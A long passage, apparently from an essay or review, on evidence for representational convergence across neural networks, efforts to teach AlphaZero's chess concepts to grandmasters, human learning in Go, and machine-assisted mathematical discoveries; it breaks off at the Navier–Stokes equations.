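Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions and set $k$ to 10, so their chance level was $10/1023$, or just under 0.01. The best match between a language model and a vision model scored 0.16. On average, the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten, about sixteen times what chance would give. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or real disagreement.

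### Correcting for chance

Other measures compare all the similarities at once. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is roughly the correlation between two networks' tables of similarities, so it depends on how far apart items are as well as on which are close. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić pointed out that the CKA expected by chance grows with the size of the network. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks whose representations vary evenly in 20 directions get a CKA of about 0.02, and with 200 directions they get about 0.2. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they have more opportunities to get a high score by chance.

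To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that the pairing with the pictures was random, and recalculated the score, including the search for the best layers. They repeated this many times. If $c$ is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles reach and $s$ is the real score, the calibrated score is

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c},$$

or zero if $s$ is below $c$. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the shuffles sometimes reach 0.5.

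They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original pictures and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to one another but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Since 0.45 is still a positive correlation, calibration weakened the evidence for global convergence but did not rule it out.

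### Larger collections of pictures

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned the evidence from nearest neighbours. In a set of 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may be unlike it because nothing closer is available, so they looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. With 15 million pairs of pictures and captions, overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for $k = 10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for $k = 1$. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, fell by a much smaller proportion in the same collections.

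Koepke and colleagues increased $k$ with the size of the collection so that a neighbourhood always covered 1 per cent of it, and the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. The models agree on broad categories but disagree on details. A vision model may group a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model groups its caption with others about the same make. These groupings cut across each other, as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's classes of planets do, but anyone can describe both in English.

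The theorem about natural latents may explain this pattern. Either a picture or its caption is usually enough to tell that the subject is a car, so a model that explains why the two go together has to represent that category. If the car's pose appears only in the picture, or its make only in the caption, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will represent that detail.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement between vision and language models. When Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write longer captions, agreement rose but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They also correlated the networks' rankings of distances between categories of photographs. The correlation was 0.79 between a vision model and a language model, and 0.94 between the least similar pair of vision models. Each kind of network arranges details consistently, which suggests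 that the disagreement is more than noise.

They also tested whether agreement keeps rising with capability. Recent language models that do better on reasoning tests than the strongest model in the 2024 study aligned less with vision models than the earlier trend predicted, and their alignment scores levelled off. On tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

### Links and distances

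In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that Gröger, Wen and Brbić had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap measures only which items are close to each other, within small neighbourhoods, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and also depends on distances. Separating these effects required a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances.

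They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all the items with the least total length. In the five-item example, A's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car and car to bus. B's tree links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to bus and bus to car. The trees share two of their four links, dog–wolf and car–bus, so the score is 0.5.

All 204 pairs of models scored above chance on both measures after calibration, and the scores generally rose with the size of the model. You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. They scaled the distances in each network and gave a link with lengths $d_A$ and $d_B$ the weight

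$$w = e^{-|\ln d_A - \ln d_B|/\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the requirement stricter.

| $\tau$ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Agreement fell at almost the same rate for neighbours and trees, and the trend with model size flattened. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on relations at both scales but much less on distances. The results for the two larger values of $\tau$ are about what one would see if shared links typically differed in length by 10 to 20 per cent. A difference of 10 per cent can change which items are neighbours, because most distances are of similar size in representations with many dimensions.

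### Why global convergence remains open

In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength. Networks that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on neighbours and trees. But networks can share neighbours or trees without agreeing on distances.

Shi and colleagues found a weakness in the argument from trees. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Both links that A and B share in the five-item example are of this kind, as were about 88 per cent of the shared links in 136 real pairs of models. The correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues had reported between the neighbour and tree scores is unsurprising if both mostly count the same links. The other links in a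 tree join clusters of neighbours, and here the networks agreed more often than chance in at least 93 per cent of pairs. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

Shi and colleagues also defended global convergence against the calibration. The chance level for neighbour overlap is the same at every layer, but for CKA it is higher at layers that vary in more directions. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the correction depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance level, even if the best match lies elsewhere. If that chance level grows with model size faster than the raw score, calibration can remove a real trend. The table gives the average rank correlation between CKA and language-model size for four families of models.

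| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibrating the best match |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layers in advance, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families.

This reply reopens the question but does not settle it in favour of the platonic hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. The results, including the neighbour-based ones that had survived calibration, can also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling all representations to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trend at BLOOMZ's middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

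### Single features and repeated training

A score for whole representations can hide agreement on particular features. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and others, who found single units in a range of vision models that respond to the same patterns. But networks often spread a feature over many units. To recover such features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Ideally, each nonzero number marks one attribute, such as having wheels.

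Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, did this for a variety of models and found that the sparse lists often agreed across vision and language more than the original representions did. They propose that models record the same attributes for each thing but encode and weight them differently. In the five-item example, A and B could record the same attributes, but A might give more weight to ancestry, which puts the dog beside the wolf, and B to living with people, which puts the dog beside the cat. This would explain why networks share many neighbours but not distances.

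The evidence for that proposal is incomplete. Bangachev and colleagues compared how the lists arrange items, which does not show that each feature in one model has a counterpart in another. Sparse autoencoders also start training from random numbers, so a stricter test would train several on the same network with different random seeds and count the features that recur. A feature that appears in only one run would be poor evidence of a concept shared between networks.

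Researchers have found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement is roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so models disagree about ten times as much about a word that is a hundred times rarer. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from too little data rather than from different concepts.

Shi and colleagues also compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds. When they enlarged the test set from 256 to 16,384 items, with $k$ fixed at 10, the overlap within these pairs barely changed, while the median overlap for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Networks with the same design and training data can thus have representations that match in fine detail.

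Shi and colleagues found that agreement between runs of a much simpler network depended on how they trained it. Under plain training, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standard for agreement on neighbours, however many examples they used. When they added a penalty for large weights, which is common in practice, the runs agreed reliably once there were enough examples. Shared training methods could therefore account for some of the agreement among larger networks.

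### The shared-data objection

Margot Stakenborg doubts that physics leads learners to one picture of the world, and she also objects that current networks learn from overlapping data that people produced. Koepke and colleagues likewise expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. People decide what to photograph and how to describe it, and the test sets contain the same kind of pictures and captions. A language model may place "wolf" near "dog" because people write about them in similar ways. Larger models usually learn from more of the same internet, so overlapping data may also explain any rise in agreement with size.

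The objection also applies to the idealised proof, because the frequencies on which the networks converge are frequencies in the data, and smoke and fire appear together in photographs as often as people photograph them together. Agreement among these networks may still partly reflect the world, since people's descriptions are mostly about the world, but we cannot tell from it whether learners without human data would agree too.

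A better test would use data that people did not select or describe. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took a step in this direction by studying world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action, in five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a pile of grains. Each model combined an existing vision network, which stayed fixed, with a new network trained to predict how the vision network would encode the next moment. The study compared new networks trained with different vision networks.

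In most environments, networks built on two different kinds of transformer became more similar to a reference network built on a third kind. Overlap between the new networks was usually lower early in training than between the vision networks, and then often rose, so the new networks were not simply copying similarities between the vision networks. A network built on ResNet, an older design, stayed different from the reference throughout. In the maze it succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, slightly more often than three of the networks that resembled the reference, so lack of skill does not explain the difference there.

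This only partly answers the shared-data objection. The vision networks had already learned from photographs that people collected, and all the new networks for an environment learned from the same simulation. Li and colleagues show that a common prediction task can make networks more alike, but not that learners with separate data would converge. Networks trained on mechanics use less human material, but in the study where they converged, the researchers had restricted them to one family of theories. Huh and colleagues expect their hypothesis to hold only for systems that do many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structure might share little with one that only drives a car.

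### Whether alignment shows what a network means

Koepke and colleagues prefer an idea from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who thought that every animal lives in its own perceived world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world, for example, consists of differences in heat, and a bat's consists of echoes. They link this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it." On this reading, the categories of a vision model and a language model could match and still differ in meaning, because they belong to different ways of dealing with the world. Fazi similarly claims that people and machines lack the common experience needed to share an abstraction.

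The measurements support only part of this reading, because low overlap does not imply that translation fails. Consider three points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of the point at (0, 0) is the one at (1, 0). If every horizontal distance is tripled, its nearest neighbour becomes the one at (0, 2), but dividing the horizontal distances by three recovers the original arrangement. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model, which could then describe pictures and answer questions about them well.

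High overlap, conversely, does not by itself show that two networks share a model of reality. Landau and Keren argue that finding the same pattern in two networks does not settle what either pattern represents. Two clocks that receive the same wrong signal, for example, will agree. That inference needs the further premise that the agreement would be a miracle unless both networks were right. This is the no-miracles argument again, and overlapping data could also explain the agreement.

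### Agreement with people and with structural realism

Agreement among networks does not guarantee that they agree with people. If networks A and B share a fraction $s$ of their neighbours, and B and people share a fraction $t$, then A and people must share at least $s + t - 1$. If $s$ and $t$ are both 0.8, A and people could share as little as 0.6. The best-matched vision and language models have an overlap of 0.16, so this bound guarantees no overlap between one model and people unless the other shares more than 84 per cent of its neighbours with people.

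Direct comparisons with people are more informative. Huh and colleagues found that models trained on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and they cite studies in which activity in networks resembles activity in brains. They concede that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, so the likeness may partly result from those design choices. People already have names for colours, so the colour comparison could not reveal a distinction that people lack.

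The networks' agreement about neighbours but not distances gives structural realism some support, although Worrall was writing about laws, not similarities among examples. Newman's objection does not apply here because the captions fix in advance which item in one network corresponds to which in the other, and the shuffling tests whether the match is better than an arbitrary pairing.

Structural realists could add that a network's distances depend partly on how it is trained. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a small idealised model, two learners with different training objectives end up with all distances in the same order, though the distances themselves differ. But this does not explain the mismatch between real vision and language models. After the researchers allowed for a shift and a change of scale, stretching the distances in any way that kept their order removed only about a tenth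 of one per cent of the mismatch. The order itself differs between these models, and the remaining similarity is mostly in broad categories, which an ordinary convergent realist would also predict.

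## Experiments in teaching people a machine's concepts

Similarity scores compare networks and people as they are, so they cannot show whether a person could learn a concept that a network uses and people lack. Researchers can test this by trying to teach the concept. If students can then apply it to new cases, it is learnable, even if no one can define it in existing words. Games suit such experiments because programs play some of them far better than people do, and anyone can check who wins.

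### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title.

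They had to find the concepts without naming them first. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations, and each position in a continuation produces a list of numbers inside the network. Let $z_t^+$ be the list $t$ moves into the line of play that AlphaZero preferred, and $z_t^-$ the list at the same depth in a worse line. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights $v$ that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

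$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the sizes of the weights, makes most of them zero. The search has to exclude a list of all zeros, which would satisfy the inequalities trivially. To favour concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the search used positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. Other positions that satisfied the same inequalities became the concept's prototypes, or worked examples.

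They then applied two filters. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than one in five of a concept's prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. Second, they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games worked better. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

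Each grandmaster received three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before instruction | Solved after instruction |
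|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts. The average gain is still larger than chance would usually produce, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

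The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted players to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. But in their own test on networks, student networks trained on one concept's prototypes also got better at random positions, so lessons about a concept can improve play in general. The grandmasters probably learned something from AlphaZero, but it is less certain that they learned the 13 concepts.

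### Learning without a translation

In one puzzle from the lessons, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to develop the piece. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The queen is usually counted as nine points and the two pieces as six, and the trade would lose if the pawn had not moved.

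Any chess player can follow this plan in familiar terms, but those terms don't explain what groups the puzzle with others under one concept. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near its own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. They best describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces, which would fit much of ordinary chess.

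The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before instruction and two of four afterwards. If learning the concept caused the improvement, the grandmaster learned something that nobody has translated, much as Kuhn learned Aristotle's "motion". But an improvement of two puzzles is weak evidence, and the weights may instead group positions that have no single idea in common.

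The results look more like a refinement of human chess concepts than a replacement for them. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it applies in which positions, and that it gives less weight to the value of the pieces. The rule that a queen is worth more than a knight and a bishop still holds, with more exceptions. A convergent realist would expect this, though the rules of chess also guarantee much of it by giving people and AlphaZero the same pieces and goal.

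*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The published abstract drops the phrase, and the experiment could not have supported it, because the first filter was meant to remove concepts that could not be taught to another network, and the grandmasters never saw those. The figure of 97.6 per cent is not a count of unteachable concepts. Schut and colleagues link it to the requirement that the student's choices initially differ from the final program's, so many concepts may have failed because earlier versions of the program had already learned them. The student was also a network of the same kind as its teacher, and a person might find different concepts hard.

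Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable" in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, a concept that people can learn is not alien. The chess study is therefore evidence that some machine concepts belong to the third outcome, replaced and untranslated but learnable. It gives no evidence about how many belong to the fourth.

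### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have taken part in a larger and less controlled version of this experiment since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose the move it played at move 37 of the second game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has passed 3,900. A player rated 1,285 points below an opponent would win about one game in 1,600.

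Players improved once they could study with such programs. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and young players improved most. Minkyu Shin and colleagues checked the cause with a natural experiment. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. In 2023 Shin and colleagues reported that players had also made more novel moves since the programs appeared, and that novelty was associated with better decisions.

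A player can make a novel move without learning a new concept. A player who memorises the program's reply to a particular opening has copied a move, but one who finds strong moves in positions the program never showed has learned something more general. The association between novelty and quality is consistent with either kind of learning. In an earlier paper, Shin and colleagues argued that the programs improve human reasoning as well as supplying moves to copy.

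The change in openings looks small over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. The game changed far more in the 1930s, when young professionals tried radically new openings. Beheim's method would miss new ideas in the middle of a game, which may be where the programs differ most from people.

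Later programs that learned without human games choose much the same openings that people had settled on before any superhuman program existed. Beheim concludes that copying cannot explain this agreement, which favours convergence. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a similar result for whole games. Across 300 years of human play, a program like AlphaGo Zero agreed with the human moves more often in more recent games. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, probably because players were copying the programs.

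Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, saw it differently. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that after losing to AlphaGo in 2017, he said computers had shown people to be "completely wrong" about Go. The two views are compatible, since players can choose the right openings and still misjudge most of what follows. Beheim also notes that AlphaGo's style would have been revolutionary to players in 1916 and totally alien to those of the feudal era. How foreign a machine's concepts seem therefore depends on how much its students already understand.

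People also learn from one another. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compared 15 groups that included three machine players in their first generation with 15 that had only people, over five generations of eight players each. It proposes that limits on human time, computation and communication determine which machine strategies a population can keep. A strategy that is hard to pass on may still survive if it can spread between people by many routes. A community could therefore learn a concept even if most individual lessons fail.

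### New words for a model's concepts

The chess study avoided words, whereas Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose adding new ones. Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For instance, after the word is trained on examples of short and long answers, a user can put it in an ordinary request to control length. They also made a word for answers that the model rates as good, so that people could use it to see what such answers are like.

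The word for length teaches a human concept to a machine, whereas the word for "good" only gives people a way to refer to the machine's concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A user would still have to learn the concept from the answers it produces, as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves.

They also grant that any concept may be describable at length in existing language, but defend new words because such descriptions are cumbersome. People who had no word for "house" could describe one each time, but they could not easily form "houseboat". On this view, a new word abbreviates a translation into existing language, which a new word for something like phlogiston could not do.

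A successor, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked models what their new words meant. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes the surprising result that a model with a word for single-sentence answers gave "lack" as a synonym, and that asking it for "a lack answer" made its answers substantially shorter. "Lack" worked as a translation for the model but was a bad one for people, because nothing in its English meaning suggests brevity. People could still learn what the word did by trying it, even though the model's translation was misleading.

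### What a model can put into words

A model can explain only the concepts it can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which internal representations a language model can report, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes it more likely to say that word, now or later. They then split the model's representation of a concept into a part built from a few of these word directions and a remainder.

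The word part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but the model's reports depended on it. In one experiment the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. When the researchers replaced the word part with that of another item, the new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the rest of the representation instead, it appeared there in 5 per cent.

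The model also uses information that does not pass through the word part. Given a Spanish passage, it normally names Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. After the researchers swapped the word direction for Spanish with the one for French, it named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model's account of its own concepts may therefore leave out much of what guides its behaviour.

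The experiment measured concepts that already have names, and the remainder may hold familiar details about them, so the result does not mean that 93 per cent of the model's concepts are untranslatable. Information can also become reportable when someone asks for it. When the model breaks lines of text at a given width, no number appears among its active word directions, but one does when someone asks how long a line is.

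The method is a form of translation, since it can only describe a state as a list of existing words. Most of these are single words or parts of words, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate items. Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some of the lists, and have not counted how many. They do not know whether these lists reflect noise, concepts without a one-word name or content they failed to recognise. Examples may be a better way to teach concepts like these, because the machine does not have to describe them, which AlphaZero, having no language, could not do.

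### From games to science

One clear success would be enough to show that people can learn a concept they did not get from other people. The chess study comes close, though its four players are too few to estimate how often such teaching works. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they expected players at the frontier of human knowledge to be best able to go beyond it. An ordinary player might have learned nothing, but a science needs only a few people to learn a concept first if they can then teach the others.

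Fixed rules also remove the difficulties that incommensurability is about, because the pieces, the legal moves and the definition of winning are the same for the grandmasters and AlphaZero. Scientists with rival theories may lack that common ground, and they also get slower feedback. AlphaZero supplied an answer to every puzzle, whereas a biologist might need months of experiments to learn whether she had applied a machine's concept correctly.

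Failures are also harder to interpret in science. Scores fell on two concepts, perhaps because the test puzzles were harder, or because the players needed more time or a chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero. A scientist's failure to learn a concept could have similar explanations, but the machine could also be wrong.

A closer test could use the double pendulum. Chen, Lipson and colleagues' network found two variables that the team could not match to any known quantity. Researchers could show physicists many motions labelled with the values of one such variable, then ask them to estimate it for new motions. A control group would study the same motions labelled with the values of a random rearrangement of the familiar variables. Success would show that physicists had learned the variable, even if they could not yet write a formula for it.

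## Machine discoveries in mathematics

When a scientist cannot follow a machine's theory, the concept may be too hard, the explanation may be poor, or the theory may be wrong. Mathematicians can rule out the last, because a computer can check a proof whether or not anyone understands it. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, passed computer checks, and as of early December no one fully understood the proof.

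### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from fixed rules and from what came before. For example, Lean defines the addition of whole numbers by two rules, $n + 0 = n$ and $n + (m+1) = (n+m) + 1$. Neither rule states that $0 + n = n$, so even that needs a proof. The first rule gives $0 + 0 = 0$. If $0 + n = n$ for some number $n$, the second rule gives $0 + (n+1) = (0+n) + 1 = n + 1$, so by induction the statement holds for every whole number.

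Proofs at this level of detail get very long, and until recently writing them was "excruciatingly tedious", according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). Mathematicians shared the work by building Mathlib, a library of standard definitions and theorems in Lean. For large projects they also wrote a blueprint, which lists every statement in a proof and shows which statements depend on which. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes software engineers spending weekend hours on single goals from a blueprint. AI systems can now write formal proofs in hours.

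Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the famous problem. Users in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* discuss how a checked proof can mislead if its author changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms.

### What proofs are for

The geometer William Thurston argued in 1994 that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proofs matter because they do this. He listed many ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a curve, a speed, and what the curve looks like under increasing magnification. They are logically equivalent, but someone who knows only one of them will miss things that the others make obvious. Early in his career, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, faster than other people could absorb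 them, and mathematicians began to leave the field. He later put more effort into explaining the background to his results.

With the four-colour theorem, mathematicians had already separated verifying a result from understanding it. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken considered the smallest map that would need five colours if the theorem were false. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which had to appear in that map. For each arrangement, a computer showed that a four-colouring of some smaller map would extend to the whole map, so no map needs five colours. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking a later version of the proof in Coq, an older system similar to Lean.

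The computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem uses only familiar concepts. A reader can follow the strategy and any single case, but there are too many cases to survey, and together they give no common reason why four colours suffice. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem and came from mathematicians' wish to know why it was true.

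### Patterns that people turned into concepts

Machine learning has also led people to new definitions. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians assign it numbers that stay the same however the loop is bent. Some of these numbers come from geometry, such as the volume of the space around the knot, measured in a particular curved geometry. Others come from algebra, such as the signature, which can be calculated from a drawing of the knot. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind, working with the Oxford mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric numbers. The network did far better than chance, so they examined which inputs affected its answers most. Three stood out, all describing the surface of a tube around the knot.

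Juhász and Lackenby combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope. Imagine starting on a short loop round the tube and walking at right angles to it until you meet it again. You will have gone once along the knot and also drifted round the tube, and the slope measures the drift. They first conjectured that the slope differs from twice the signature by at most a fixed multiple of the volume, plus a constant. The data supported this, but the mathematicians constructed counterexamples. They then proved that

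$$|2\sigma - s| \le \frac{c\,V}{r^3},$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature, $s$ the slope, $V$ the volume and $c$ a constant. The number $r$ is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops.

The second example concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as $y^2 = x^3 + x + 1$. For a prime number $p$, one counts the pairs $(x, y)$ that satisfy the equation when only remainders after division by $p$ matter. Subtracting this count from $p$ gives a number called $a_p$. For this curve and $p = 5$ there are 8 pairs, so $a_5 = -3$. A curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. In 2022 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov studied programs that predicted the rank surprisingly well from lists of $a_p$. To find out why, they averaged $a_p$ over many curves of the same rank and plotted the averages against $p$. The averages rose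 and fell in waves, which they named murmurations after the flocking of starlings.

In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for waves of this kind in modular forms, a larger family of functions that includes a counterpart of every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. Because it averages over the larger family, the formula does not by itself explain the waves among elliptic curves. Mathematicians have nonetheless learned the concept and look for murmurations elsewhere.

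In both examples, the program showed that one set of numbers contained information about another, and people then found the concept. Nobody translated a definition of slope or murmuration from either network. Both cases are good evidence that machine learning can lead people to new concepts, but weaker evidence that people can learn concepts a machine already has.

### What machines had proved by late 2026

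In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the better ones, found a way to multiply two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 7 multiplications instead of 8 for two-by-two matrices, and applying it twice gives 49 for four-by-four matrices. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying it out, but the list of products doesn't explain why 48 are enough.

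Language models then began to settle open problems. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, two equilateral triangles with unit sides that share a side give 5 such pairs among 4 points. He conjectured that the number never grows much faster than $n$. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model refuted this by finding arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta$ above zero and arbitrarily large $n$. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the work has already inspired further results.

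In August an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, except those at the negative even integers. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of the relevant zeros, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) credits decades of earlier research for the methods. Two Anthropic mathematicians wrote a concise version for experts, the specialists Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper, and Claude produced a formal proof.

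On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The number of attempts would matter for scientific theories, but a formally checked proof is equally sound however many problems the model attempted. However, a large part of the release had no formal check. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports 300 formalised results, and a company representative said that about half had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

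Readers had mixed reactions. Kontorovich wrote that anyone who had proved the release's result on the zeta function would receive "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). People had edited the paper on that result to make it readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and thought a journal editor should have thrown it away. Bad writing is enough to explain such a reaction, so the reaction is not evidence of alien concepts.

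### Navier–Stokes and the paper that does not match

OpenAI had announced its most famous result on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\nabla^2 u + f.$$

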